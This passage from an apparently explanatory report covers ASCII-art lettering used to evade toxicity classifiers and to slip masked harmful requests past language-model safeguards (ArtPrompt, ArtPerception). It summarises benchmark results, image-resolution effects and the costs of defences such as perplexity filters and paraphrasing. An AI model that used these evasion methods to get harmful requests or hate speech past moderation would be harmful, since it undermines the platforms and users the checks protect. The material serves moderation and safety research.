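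A year later, *Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) reported new tests with nine language models and three dedicated classifiers. The table shows how often toxic phrases evaded seven of these systems. All of them date from 2024 or earlier except o3-mini, which is from 2025.

| System | Drawn phrase | Look-alike letters | Words split by spaces | Misspellings |
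|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 4% | 0% | 16% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 12% | 0% | 8% |
| Perspective | 100% | 100% | 28% | 48% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 100% | 100% | 60% | 72% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 | 43% | 52% | 44% | 48% |
| Phi-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Drawing the phrase in ASCII art made the most difference with GPT-4o and o3-mini, which usually detected phrases disguised in other ways. Llama Guard 3, a 2024 classifier, missed all the drawn phrases, but it also missed 92% of the misspelled ones, so its result is little evidence of a weakness specific to ASCII art.

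The last two rows are exceptions to the perfect evasion rate that the paper's abstract still reports across a diverse set of models. Phi-3.5, a 2024 model, appears to have caught every drawing, although it missed every one in the 2024 version of the study.

### What counted as a miss

Berezin and colleagues counted a miss whenever a system labelled a toxic drawing as non-toxic. This doesn't measure how the system treats harmless messages, so a classifier that flags everything would have an evasion rate of zero even if it couldn't read any of the letters.

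They therefore also tested harmless phrases and calculated an F1 score, which does penalise false alarms. For each class of message, toxic or harmless,

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + missed + wrongly included)

The final score is the average over the two classes. Here are four invented classifiers on a forum that bans "teapot", each tested on 100 drawings of the banned word and 100 harmless messages:

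| Classifier | Banned drawings missed | Harmless messages flagged | Evasion rate | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0.33 |
| Flags everything | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0.33 |
| Flips a coin | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Reads 90% of the drawings | 10 | 0 | 10% | 0.95 |

Phi-3.5, the 2024 model that missed no toxic drawings, had an F1 score of 0.34. If the test used equal numbers of toxic and harmless messages, as the scores suggest, Phi-3.5 must have flagged about 99% of the harmless ones. By the same calculation, Llama 3.2, also from 2024, flagged 57% of the toxic drawings and about 60% of the harmless phrases. Neither model appears to have read the drawings. Berezin and colleagues also attribute the low evasion rates to indiscriminate flagging.

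Phi-3.5 probably went from missing everything to flagging everything because the test changed. The 2025 version instructed models to treat borderline messages as toxic, and a model that can't read a message may classify it as borderline. A platform could cause the same reversal by rewording its own instructions, without making the classifier any better at reading ASCII art.

### Noticing a drawing without reading it

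A model can recognise that a message contains ASCII art without working out how the rows line up or what they spell, because rows of repeated symbols look very different from prose.

In a separate test, Berezin and colleagues asked models only whether a text contained ASCII art. They used ordinary fonts and two kinds of letters that they had designed to be harder to notice. One kind consists of readable, harmless text arranged in the shape of large letters. The other consists of symbols that a tokenizer reserves for special purposes, such as marking the end of a text. The table gives the share of drawings that five 2024 models noticed:

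| 2024 model | Ordinary fonts | Letters filled with text | Letters made of reserved symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 77% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 84% | 0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 20% | 0% | 0% |

In 2024, GPT-4o detected every drawing in an ordinary font, with few false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, detected 86% of them, but its F1 score of 0.69 implies that it also misclassified nearly half of the ordinary texts as ASCII art.

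Text-filled letters probably go unnoticed because the model can process the filling as ordinary prose and nothing prompts it to check for anything else. Reserved symbols cause a different problem. The model has learned to treat them as signals about the structure of its input, and they can replace the pattern of characters and spaces that makes a drawing recognisable. Berezin and colleagues found that such input could also disrupt simple tasks, and that some answers were incomplete or empty.

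Reading was much harder than noticing. When Berezin and colleagues asked the models in the 2025 study to extract the hidden phrases, none recovered any. The test was strict because an answer had to contain the whole phrase, so a model that got all but one letter right still failed.

The models often answered "hello" or "hello world" instead. Berezin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had seen ASCII-art lettering in training without learning to read it. "Hello" is a common choice for demonstrating a font, so it may be a good guess when a model can't read the letters. In moderation, though, this guess could lead a platform to let a toxic message through. If the classifier reported that it couldn't read the message, the platform would have a reason to ask a person to check it.

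### How far the 100% rate extends

The benchmark has thousands of drawings but only 26 phrases, nearly all of them one or two words long. If these were a random sample of short insults, a detector's failure to catch any of the 26 would still be compatible with a true evasion rate as low as about 87%, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. The many fonts give stronger evidence that the result doesn't depend on one style of lettering, but they don't show what happens with longer messages or other languages.

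The rates for the simpler disguises may be based on even less data. In the 2025 results they are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each rate was measured on 25 phrases. If so, GPT-4o's 4% for look-alike letters represents a single missed phrase. But the gap between 4% and 100% on this 2024 model is far too large to be due to chance.

Berezin and colleagues also left out fonts that build a letter from small copies of itself, such as an S made of small s's, because a model could read the word directly from the characters. Their list also lacks the keyboard-key and playing-card fonts that models read best in the ArtPerception tests. These omissions make ToxASCII a cleaner test of shape recognition, but the 100% rate applies only to fonts without such clues. A classifier might be able to read a font picked at random.

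A disguised insult must also remain readable to people. Berezin and colleagues chose fonts they considered easy to read, but didn't measure how many people could read them. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) measured readability for another disguise, which hides toxic words in harmless text through layout and visual emphasis. With their most readable arrangement, 92% of participants recognised the harmful content. Ten moderation systems detected between 45% and 100% of the plain messages, depending on the system and type of harm, but at most 17% of the disguised ones.

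The participants knew they were looking for harmful content, so casual readers would probably notice less. Much of the evasion came from the harmless text around the hidden words. Mixing the two without visual emphasis evaded Perspective about 70% of the time, compared with 99% for the full disguise. The study is still useful evidence that people and text classifiers, including some systems released in 2025, can disagree widely about the same message.

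Neither version of ToxASCII includes a language model newer than o3-mini. *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes* (Hua and West, 2026) tested eight vision-language models, most of them newer, but gave them the drawings as images. Chong's 2026 reading test used text, and no model read a whole string exactly. However, the strings were longer than most insults, and Gemini 3 Flash recovered some of the characters. Current models might therefore catch some ToxASCII phrases, but they are unlikely to catch most of them.

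### Hateful drawings on a real platform

Wang and colleagues report hostile ASCII art in online comments but don't say how common it is. The best count comes from Steam, an online computer game shop where users can comment on each other's profiles. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism, searched more than 610 million public comments, along with profile and group descriptions, for 177 known drawings. It found 1.18 million matches and considered 1.09 million of them clearly hateful or extremist (*Steam-Powered Hate*, 2024).

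About 809,000 of the matches were comments on user profiles, posted from 424,439 accounts. They made up at least one in roughly 750 comments, and the accounts were about 1% of those that had commented. Nearly 99% of these accounts had posted such a drawing fewer than ten times, so a few obsessive users can't explain the total.

The true number is probably higher. ADL searched only for drawings it already knew. It allowed for small alterations but set the matching rules to avoid false positives, even if that meant missing real cases. It found no false positives in the random samples it checked.

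A 2024 letter from Senator Warner's office to Valve, the company that owns Steam, describes the findings as more than a million "unique hate-images", but ADL found that most were exact copies of one another.

Just over half of the matches were versions of the swastika, and a racial slur was also among the most common drawings. ToxASCII tests only words, so it doesn't cover the most common kind of hateful drawing on Steam. Steam users can't put images in comments, so they have to make any pictures from characters. Other platforms may have far less ASCII art.

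The matches don't show how often users drew something to evade a filter. Steam's public content policy didn't mention hate or extremism, and many of these comments may have faced no serious check. Some individual cases are clearly evasion, however. One user added lines of dashes to a drawn swastika and wrote underneath that there was no swastika there.

ADL also found that several swastika drawings almost disappeared from late 2019 until September 2020, then returned in the same form. ADL infers that Steam blocked them for a time. If so, a platform can suppress popular drawings by matching copies, without a classifier that can recognize what they show. Matching works only for drawings that people copy, but an ASCII-art generator can produce a new one for any word.

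### Blocking all ASCII art

Models are much better at noticing ordinary ASCII art than at reading it, so a platform could remove every drawing, whatever it spells. Berezin and colleagues raised this possibility in 2024. The downside depends mainly on how many of the drawings are harmless.

Suppose a forum receives a million messages a day, 1% of the messages contain ASCII art, and 5% of those drawings are hostile. The detector detects 99% of the drawings and misclassifies 0.5% of other messages, such as tables or computer code, as ASCII art.

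| Type of message | Posted | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile drawings | 500 | 495 |
| Harmless drawings | 9,500 | 9,405 |
| Other messages | 990,000 | 4,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 14,850 |

The forum removes nearly all the hostile drawings, but they make up only 3.3% of what it removes. For each one, it loses 29 messages that it had no reason to remove as hostile drawings. In general,

hostile share of removals = (a × h × t) / (a × t + (1 − a) × f)

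where a is the share of messages with ASCII art, h the share of those drawings that are hostile, t the share of drawings that the detector notices, and f the share of other messages that it mistakes for drawings.

If half of the drawings were hostile, the share would rise to 33%, or two unnecessary removals for each hostile drawing. The filter could therefore be reasonable in a chat that people regularly flood with abuse, but a nuisance on a programming forum, where people draw diagrams in their code. The Steam figures don't show which case is more typical, because ADL didn't count harmless drawings.

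Even a small false-alarm rate matters when most messages are ordinary text. GPT-4o's 2024 F1 score of 0.99 for detecting ASCII art is consistent with mistaking about 2% of plain texts for drawings. At that rate, the forum would wrongly remove 19,800 ordinary messages a day instead of 4,950. The same 2024 model scored 1.00 in the 2025 study, which implies a rate below 1%, but messages full of code or tables would probably be harder to distinguish from ASCII art than the short phrases in these tests.

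The forum could send the flagged messages to moderators instead of deleting them. This would avoid most unnecessary removals, but at ten seconds each, moderators would spend about 41 hours a day reviewing 14,850 messages to find 495 hostile drawings.

Some services do filter messages by form. YouTube (2013) listed improved ASCII-art detection among its measures against a rise in comment spam. Moobot, a moderation program for chats on the streaming site Twitch, removes messages by default if they contain special block characters, or if they have at least 15 characters and more than 40% are symbols, according to its page *Automatically moderate Twitch chat with message filters*. The minimum length spares short emoticons such as ¯\\\_(ツ)\_/¯.

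A symbol limit catches dense drawings made of number signs, but it would usually miss letters filled with ordinary words, which contain few symbols. The 2024 version of GPT-4o also detected none of the text-filled letters. People who draw diagrams or cats have no reason to disguise them, so a ban on ASCII art would reliably remove their messages while missing some messages from people trying to evade it.

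## ASCII art sent as an image to vision-language models

A screenshot of a word drawn in ASCII art keeps the rows lined up, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct the columns from a sequence of tokens, which is the main problem with reading ASCII art as text. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, typically cuts an image into small square patches and converts each patch into numbers that the language model can process. If lost layout were the only difficulty, such a model should read the word almost as easily as a person does.

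Sending ASCII art as an image helps vision-language models recognize it, but mostly when it depicts things such as dogs and trees. The models still have difficulty reading words drawn in ASCII art, especially when the characters that fill the letters also spell something.

### Pictures and strings seen as images

On ASCIIEval, the four-option picture test, GPT-5's accuracy was 55.90% with text and 87.81% with images. Jia and colleagues also gave models both versions at once:

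| Model | Released | Image only | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 87.81% | 86.40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 83.07% | 81.64% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 82.62% | 75.41% |
| CogVLM2 19B | 2024 | 67.80% | 66.68% |
| Qwen-VL | 2023 | 52.32% | 40.09% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 40.41% | 36.68% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2025 | 34.83% | 37.01% |

Adding the text version of a drawing to its image usually lowered accuracy, which Jia and colleagues attribute to interference between the two inputs. They write that every model lost accuracy, but their full results include five open models that gained between 0.2 and 2.7 points. The text could have helped, because models struggle with different drawings in each version. They do better on small drawings than on large ones as text, but better on large ones as images, perhaps because a large drawing looks more like an ordinary picture. A model that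 relied on the better version each time would beat its image-only score.

ASCIIBench reports a similar pattern. GPT-5-mini scored 84.13% with images alone and 73.84% with images and text together, while the three 2024 models that accepted both lost at most 2.4 points when text was added. Luo and colleagues averaged these scores over classes, some of which contain very few pictures. If every picture counts equally, GPT-5-mini loses only about four points.

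Luo and colleagues also rendered the drawings in a proportional font, where an "i" takes up less room than an "m", so the columns no longer lined up. GPT-5 still scored about 71%, which they take as evidence that models read the characters rather than use their positions. But they give no score for GPT-5 with a fixed-width font, so the test doesn't show how much the misalignment affected its score.

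Random strings were much harder to read than pictures. When Chong sent drawn strings as images, four of the five models read none of them exactly. Gemini 3 Flash's reported accuracy was 0.16%, which can't be quite right because one correct string in 500 would be 0.2%. The average similarity between its answers and the correct strings rose from 39.38% with text to 55.48% with images, and GPT-5.2's rose from 12.50% to 28.20%. The similarity scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout hardly changed.

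Newer models aren't always better at recognizing ASCII art in images. In *GestaltBench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) turned animal photographs into 321 images made of characters and told the models to ignore the individual characters and look at the overall shape. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, named 47.35% of the animals and GPT-5.1 named 44.55%, but GPT-5.5 named only 0.93% and Gemini 3.5 Flash named none. Seven people averaged 68.57% on a sample of the images.

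GPT-5.5 recognised about 80% of ordinary animal photographs, so its difficulty was with animals drawn in characters. About 94% of the drawings in ASCIIEval use characters to trace outlines, but Pu and colleagues used them as shading, so the animal appears only as a pattern of denser and lighter areas. Large letters built from fill characters are closer to the shaded drawings. Pu and colleagues also gave the models no list of options to choose from.

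### Small text and large shapes

Here is a large T made from the word ROSE:

```
ROSEROSEROSE
ROSEROSEROSE
    ROSE
    ROSE
    ROSE
    ROSE
```

A person can see both the T and the roses. To find out which of the two a model uses, Wang and colleagues drew each of 100 negative words, such as "bitter" and "shabby", in seven versions, each with a different kind of fill character. They sent the 700 drawings as images and asked whether the emotional tone was positive, neutral or negative. None of the fill characters were negative, so a negative answer should mean that the model had recognised the large word.

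The table gives the share of negative answers. All the models are from 2024 except the Qwen model, which is from early 2025.

| Fill characters | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Qwen VL 72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid blocks | 100% | 84% | 84% | 40% | 30% |
| Symbols | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Capital letters | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
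| Positive words | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive emoji | 88% | 88% | 92% | 32% | 23% |
| Lines from positive poems | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The wrong answers tended to match the text that filled the large shape. When the text was random letters, models mostly answered "neutral". When it was positive words, GPT-4o (2024) answered "positive" 80% of the time and explained that the image expressed love and joy. Wang and colleagues call this a text-priority bias, in which the model bases its answer on the small readable text and disregards the large shape.

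The meaning of the small text can't fully explain these failures, because four of the five models also scored 0% when the large word was made of symbols such as "$" and "#", which carry no cheerful message. The symbols' shapes may be enough to hide the word, since they leave gaps and sharp edges, while solid blocks merge into continuous strokes that look almost like ordinary print.

Emoji are an exception, because most models recognised the large word even though emoji are clearly positive. Wang and colleagues suggest that models process emoji as part of the picture rather than as text. They note that responses took 35% longer, but this is weak evidence because longer processing could have many causes. The suggestion is still plausible, because emoji contain no letters to transcribe.

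GPT-4o's results from 2024 are better evidence that meaning matters. Wang and colleagues showed the model each drawing beside the same text in plain print and asked it to rate their similarity from 1 to 10. The average rating fell from 6.96 for symbols to 5.80 for digits, 2.57 for letters and 1.97 for poems, although a standard measure of image similarity hardly changed.

Jia and colleagues also found that open models that scored higher on tests of reading text in images tended to score lower on ASCIIEval's images. Qwen-VL, from 2023, beat its 2025 successor by more than 17 points. Jia and colleagues think developers have optimised newer open models to read characters at the expense of seeing the shapes they form. A correlation across a few model families can't prove this, and GPT-5 shows that a model can be good at recognising outline drawings without being poor at reading text.

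Training can recover much of the accuracy that models lose when ASCII art is sent as an image. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on their separate set of ASCII-art images, which raised its accuracy from 34.83% to 75.83%. Training only the part that processes images raised it to 75.48%, while training only the language part raised it to just 35.99%. The weakness therefore seems to be mainly in how the model encodes the image.

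### Hints, spacing and smaller images

Wang and colleagues tried several ways to direct GPT-4o to the large word. Telling it not to use text recognition changed nothing. Giving it three worked examples raised its accuracy from 60% to 84% when the large word was made of digits and from 4% to 40% when it was made of letters. Accuracy stayed at zero with positive words and poems, even though one of the examples explained how positive words could form a negative one.

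Showing the plain printed word beside the drawing raised GPT-4o's recognition to 55% for letters, but recognition stayed at zero for poems.

Changing the image worked better. Wang and colleagues tested this on 20 words, so each word counts for five percentage points. With small fill characters and moderate gaps between them, GPT-4o's 2024 accuracy reached 65% for letters and 60% for poems. With larger fill characters, it was zero or nearly zero for both.

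Shrinking the whole image had the largest effect. For poems, the 2024 model's accuracy rose from 0% at 1200 × 600 pixels to 90% at 400 × 200. Wang and colleagues conclude that their methods improved accuracy only minimally, which is hard to reconcile with this result. At the smallest size, people also had trouble reading the individual fill characters.

Qwen2.5-VL also improved on ASCIIEval when Jia and colleagues reduced the image resolution. Its accuracy rose from 34.83% to 52.32% at the lowest setting, with smaller gains at intermediate settings. The paper describes the lowest setting as a maximum of 16 pixels, but 16 pixels could hardly show a recognizable object, so the number probably refers to image patches. The 52.32% is identical to the older Qwen-VL's score, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

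### Why shrinking can help

Suppose a large letter is 240 pixels tall and each fill character is 12 pixels tall. Shrinking the image to a third of its width and height has several effects:

1. Each new pixel averages about nine old ones, so the thin lines of the fill characters blur into grey.
2. The fill characters are now only 4 pixels tall, too small to read.
3. The white gaps between them also turn grey, which joins the separate characters into a continuous stroke.
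4. The large letter is still 80 pixels tall, so it now looks like ordinary, slightly blurred print.

The image also takes up fewer patches, so the model has fewer pieces to combine into a letter.

Shrinking works only within limits, because at some point the large letter becomes unreadable as well. If m is the smallest height at which a model can read a character, f the height of a fill character and k the number of fill characters from the top to the bottom of the large letter, a suitable scale s satisfies

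m / (k × f) ≤ s < m / f

With f = 12, k = 20 and m = 8, the scale can range from about 0.03 to 0.67. If the letter is only five fill characters tall, like those in the earlier drawing of TEA, the lower limit rises to 0.13, so smaller drawings leave less room for error.

Real models don't have a single value of m. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the 2024 model GPT-4o did best at 700 × 350 pixels for digits, 500 × 250 for letters and 400 × 200 for poems. Perhaps GPT-4o could still guess familiar words from blurred letters, so a poem needed more blurring to become illegible.

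The blurring and the smaller number of patches could each explain the improvement. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two effects using 1,076 images from a real moderation system. These images aren't ASCII art, but they also hide large text that people can read by squinting. Peng and colleagues scored the transcriptions from 0 to 100, with partial credit for near misses.

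Blurring the images without reducing the number of patches raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 26.4 to 39.3. Limiting the input to 64 patches without blurring raised it to 29.2, and doing both raised it to 67.0. Fine detail therefore seems to be the main obstacle. The number of patches may matter too, but reducing it also removes some detail, so the test couldn't fully isolate its effect.

İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) gave a cleaner demonstration in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* by printing sharply outlined letters over softly shaded ones. At 512 × 512 pixels, people read 96.3% of the shaded texts, while none of six recent models read more than 1%, even when told to ignore the outlines. At 64 × 64 pixels, the models read between 93.7% and 100% of them. The outlined text became unreadable at that size, so shrinking an image can hide one message and reveal another.

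Shrinking the images doesn't help every model. On the moderation images, reducing the width and height to an eighth raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 18.15 to 27.90, but made almost no difference to Claude Opus 5 (22.26 to 22.41) or GPT-6 Astra (8.33 to 8.13). At a fixed size of 40 × 40 pixels, Gemini reached 44.91, while Claude fell to 11.07.

### Eight fills at ten sizes

Hua and West repeated the sentiment test with smaller steps in image size. They took 20 English and 20 Chinese words from lists of offensive language and drew them with the same seven kinds of fill, plus an eighth made of positive Chinese words. They sent each drawing to eight models at ten sizes, from a tenth of the full width and height up to full size. As before, a negative answer counted as a detection.

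Averaged over models, languages and sizes, the detection rates were:

| Fill characters | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Solid blocks | 45.3% |
| Positive emoji | 41.2% |
| Positive Chinese words | 20.6% |
| Lines from positive poems | 19.0% |
| Positive English words | 6.2% |

Rates for symbols, digits and letters were between 13.6% and 27.4%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate with solid blocks, at 78.8%, while Mistral Small 3.2 had rates at or near zero for most kinds of fill. Neither Gemini 3 Flash nor Kimi K2.5, the two strongest models, detected any of the English test words at full size.

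Detection usually fell as the image got larger. Of the 64 pairings of eight models with eight fills, two had no detections at any size, so they could not be tested for a trend. Of the other 62, 37 showed a statistically significant decline after correction for the large number of tests, and none showed a significant rise.

With letters, digits, words and poems, at least six of the eight models had a significant decline, but only one did with solid blocks. The shrinking explanation predicts this difference, because a solid block has no fine detail to remove.

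Hua and West also estimated the size at which each model detects half of the words. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives a smooth curve for the probability of detection p at scale r:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × r

At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the threshold is r = −α / β. If α is 3 and β is −6, the threshold is 0.5. The curve gives a detection rate of 86% at a scale of 0.2 and 14% at 0.8, so the model usually detects the word in images below half size.

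The threshold has this meaning only if β is negative. Six pairs had a trend in the other direction, though none of those trends was significant. A threshold below zero means the model stays under 50% at every size tested, and one above 1 means it stays over 50%. If size makes little difference, β is close to zero and the division becomes unstable. For Grok 4.1 Fast with poems, the estimate was −6.37, with a 95% confidence interval from −56 to 43, which is too wide to support any useful conclusion about image size.

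The curve also can't rise and then fall, although detection must drop once the image is small enough. A threshold of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that smaller images are always better.

Hua and West found significant differences between English and Chinese words in only 30 of 640 comparisons. But each comparison used just 20 words per language. After their correction, even no detections in one language and seven in the other would not have been significant, so they could easily have missed moderate differences.

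The language of the fill may matter more. With Chinese words as fill, the two Chinese-built models detected 69% of the drawings at the smallest size, against 36% for the other six models. At full size, the Chinese-built models detected none, while the others detected a little over a tenth. Hua and West suggest that models trained on more Chinese text read the small words more easily, which interferes with detecting the drawing. This explanation fits the bias towards small text, but two models are too few to test it.

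### A sentiment label and a moderation decision

A moderator wants to know whether a message breaks a rule, which is different from whether its tone is negative. Hua and West published eight of Gemini 3 Flash's answers for words drawn in solid blocks. In one, the model correctly transcribed a respelled insult but labelled it neutral, describing it as plain text with no emotional content. This counted as a missed detection, although a prompt that asked about offensive language might have caught it.

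Such cases make the models look worse at reading than they are. If a model reads 80% of the drawn words but labels a quarter of those neutral, its detection rate is 60%. The detection rate can also overstate how well a model reads, since the model might label a cluttered image negative without having read anything. And a correct negative label isn't always relevant to moderation, because the list that Wang and colleagues used includes words like "cheap" and "bitter", which hardly any forum would ban.

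The sentiment results are more convincing when they compare fills or sizes. The large words are the same in each condition, so a model's reluctance to call a word negative can't easily explain why detection drops sharply when letters replace solid blocks. The absolute rates are less reliable estimates of how much a moderation system would miss. Researchers could measure that by asking the same model to transcribe each drawn word and, separately, to apply a written rule to it, with the plain printed word as a control.

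The closest evidence comes from hateful messages hidden in AI-generated scenes, which aren't ASCII art. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) tested six moderation classifiers, and none recognised more than 20.9% of the hate speech or 24.5% of the hate symbols. Microsoft's moderation service recognised only 21.7% of the hate speech even when the image showed it openly, so the disguise doesn't account for every miss.

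Vision-language models did even worse on the hidden messages. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) reports that nine of them reached at most 10.2% in earlier tests, even when prompts warned them about illusions. Asking directly about harm would probably catch some drawn words that a sentiment label misses, but these results suggest it wouldn't be enough when the model doesn't detect the word.

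## Defences and what they cost

In 2024 Jiang and colleagues tested ArtPrompt against three defences that act on a request before the target model receives it. Other researchers had developed these defences for jailbreaks in general, especially those that append a string found by automated search. None is designed to decode the ASCII art.

### Filtering, rewriting and splitting the request

A perplexity filter rejects improbable text. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-2, a small and old language model, to calculate

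perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability that GPT-2 gives each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token in a random-looking string has a probability of 0.1%, the perplexity is 1,000. A drawing can score far lower because it repeats itself. If nine tokens in ten have a probability of 80% and every tenth has 0.1%, the perplexity is only about 2.4.

The filter refused any request with a perplexity of 175.57 or more, the highest score among the plain harmful instructions in the test. In these 2024 tests, it lowered ArtPrompt's average success rate with several fonts from 52% to 50%. A lower threshold might stop more drawings, but it would also reject some harmless but unusual text, such as a list of part numbers.

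Paraphrasing changes the request instead of rejecting it. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword each request and sent the new version to the target model. A model that rewords a text writes it afresh, and it can easily lose spaces that wouldn't matter in prose. Here is a T before and after losing the spaces at the start of each line:

```
#####      #####
  #        #
  #        #
  #        #
```

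The shape on the right is no longer a T. The rewording model could also leave out the drawing or replace it with a guess.

The third defence splits the text into different tokens. Jiang and colleagues randomly skipped 20% of the tokenizer's merges. This can disable an attack string that works only as one exact sequence of tokens, but a drawing doesn't depend on exact tokens in the same way.

The table shows ArtPrompt's success rates with several fonts in the 2024 tests:

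| 2024 test | No defence | Perplexity filter | Paraphrasing | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 78% | 70% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 28% | 36% | 56% |
| Claude 2 | 52% | 50% | 8% | 30% |
| Gemini Pro | 76% | 76% | 52% | 86% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 18% | 30% | 32% |
| Average | 52% | 50% | 39% | 52% |

Paraphrasing had the lowest average attack success rate, mostly because of Claude 2. In the 2024 tests, it cut the attack's success rate on that model from 52% to 8%, even though the model's non-refusal rate rose from 60% to 70%. Paraphrasing therefore seems to have worked by destroying the hidden word, not by helping the model to refuse.

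The increases on GPT-4 and Llama 2 were two and five of the 50 instructions, which could be chance. Llama 2's non-refusal rate also rose in 2024, from 68% to 90%, which is harder to dismiss as chance. The rewording may have removed odd decoding instructions that made the request look suspicious, but left enough of the sentence for the model to guess the missing word.

Splitting the tokens differently left the 2024 average at 52% only because large changes cancelled out. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra spaces acted as a new font, which was even less likely to cause a refusal. Shorter tokens may also have made the drawings easier to read. In the earlier drawing of H, one token contained the whole crossbar, and a model might line up the stems more easily if it received the five number signs separately.

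Yang and colleagues tested the same kinds of defence against ArtPerception on seven models from 2024 and early 2025. The average success rate fell from 35% to 27% with the perplexity filter, 29% with paraphrasing and 27% with different tokens. On Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, paraphrasing raised the rate from 30% to 33.75%, which is six more successes in 160 requests. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that paraphrasing can help the attack, but that difference could easily be chance.

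Neither team measured what these defences do to harmless requests. Paraphrasing is probably the most disruptive, because people often need the model to receive their exact words. It could ruin a poem that someone wants help with, or break a Python program by changing its indentation. It also adds a call to another model for every request.

### Counting characters per token

A filter that takes less compute uses the tokenizer to measure a text's average number of characters per token, and flags the text if the average falls below a threshold. Ordinary words often have tokens of their own, but encoded text usually breaks into short fragments. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives the example of a 613-character English passage that takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. The same passage in a Caesar cipher takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The thresholds for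 the four tokenizers tested were between 2.69 and 2.92.

Zychlinski and Kainan tested the filter on nearly 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each: binary, Base64, a Caesar cipher, reversed text and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. The filter distinguished each kind of disguised prompt from the originals with more than 99% accuracy. None of the disguises was ASCII art, and there are reasons to doubt that the result would carry over to it.

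The earlier drawing of H has 29 characters in 13 tokens, or 2.2 characters per token, so the filter would flag it. Wider letters might pass, because a row of twenty number signs or twenty spaces might be a single token, which could raise the average above that of prose. Letters filled with ordinary words would also be likely to pass, because their tokens are mostly ordinary words.

The plain sentence around a drawing also raises the average token length. Zychlinski and Kainan handle mixed text by moving a short window along the prompt, for example five tokens at a time, and checking each part separately. This should help detect small drawings that break into short tokens, but not wide drawings or letters built out of words.

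The filter seems to flag few ordinary English prompts. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, its accuracy was the same, 99.6%, for four of the five disguises, which suggests that the errors were mainly the same ordinary prompts each time. If so, the filter wrongly flagged about 0.8% of ordinary prompts. The rate could be higher for people who send a lot of code or numbers.

Chinese and Arabic cause a bigger problem, because ordinary text in these languages can also have few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan propose using GPT-2's tokenizer to recognise such text first. The tokenizer breaks many Chinese characters into several pieces, and when a program decodes the pieces separately, their combined length exceeds that of the original. The filter can then treat the text as foreign-language text rather than disguised text. They don't test disguised Chinese or Arabic, so this exception could let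 some disguised messages through.

### Reading the drawing as an image

A platform could instead render the message as an image and try to read the large word. For a masked request, it could put the word back into the sentence in plain letters before the target model receives it. For an insult, it could pass the word to an ordinary moderation classifier.

The obvious tool is optical character recognition (OCR), software that transcribes text from images. In 2024 Berezin and colleagues tried two free programs, Tesseract and EasyOCR, and suggested shrinking or blurring the image to make the fill characters unreadable. The programs read some drawings correctly, but not consistently across fonts and phrases. In the 2025 version of the study, Berezin and colleagues report that neither program recovered any of the toxic phrases. Both returned isolated symbols, such as slashes and vertical bars.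 Handwritten rules for lining up the characters also failed, because people's drawings have no consistent layout.

A vision-language model may read the shrunken image better than OCR software, but the resolution experiments by Hua and West found no single size that suited every model. A platform could check each image at several sizes and flag it if any check finds a banned word. This would also multiply the chances of a mistake. With k independent checks that each have a false-alarm rate of f,

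overall false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If their mistakes were independent, five checks that each have a 1% false-alarm rate would together flag 4.9% of harmless images. Real checks of the same image would share some mistakes, so the increase would probably be smaller, but the platform would still pay for all five.

Shrinking also creates a new way to hide text. A person could draw a large, harmless TEA and fill the letters with small insults, and only TEA would be readable at the reduced size. Berezin and colleagues therefore recommend checking both the large letters and the text inside them. The platform already has the small text as characters, so it can run an ordinary classifier on the original message and use the shrunken image only to read the large word.

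When letters are made of a tokenizer's reserved symbols, Berezin and colleagues recommend first splitting each symbol into its ordinary characters, before the model receives the message. The message can then be treated as normal ASCII art. They don't report how well this works.

Rendering every message would take a lot of computation on a busy platform. Detecting ASCII art first and rendering only the messages that contain it would avoid most of that computation. Unlike blocking all ASCII art, it would also leave harmless drawings in place. But the detection step would miss many letters filled with ordinary text, which are the drawings that most need checking.

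### Separate classifiers

Yang and colleagues also tested ArtPerception against two moderation classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard and Microsoft's commercial service, Azure Content Safety. The models in the table date from 2024, except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is from 2025.

| Target model | No defence | Llama Guard | Azure Content Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.8% | 12.5% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0% | 14.4% | 26.3% |
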